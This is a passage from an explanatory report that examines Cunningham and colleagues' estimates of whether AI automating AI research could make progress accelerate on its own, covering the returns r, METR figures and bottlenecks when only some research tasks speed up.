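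At 9% a point, the loop would sustain itself only if r were above about 1.8, and only the estimate for SAT solving is that high. That estimate counts only authors as research input, but the condition depends on the return to researchers and computing together, which would be lower. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4% a point and r would have to be above about 3.6.

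The return of 1 is uncertain. It uses an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for all of AI development. With the same growth in input, these would give returns of about 1.1 and 2.1, and the second is high enough for the loop to sustain itself at 9% a point. The gain per point also seems to be rising as models improve. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

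AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total computation is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts start out equal and AI makes the part it can improve 100 times more efficient, total efficiency rises by only a factor of 1.98. Progress would surge and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other part.

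They expect the biggest gains where testing an improvement takes little compute, as in making a model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of network, which can require expensive training runs to test. Improvements to chess engines, SAT solvers and linear-programming solvers also take little compute to test, so the values of r for these programs are more likely to carry over to the routine optimisation of language models than to the search for new designs.
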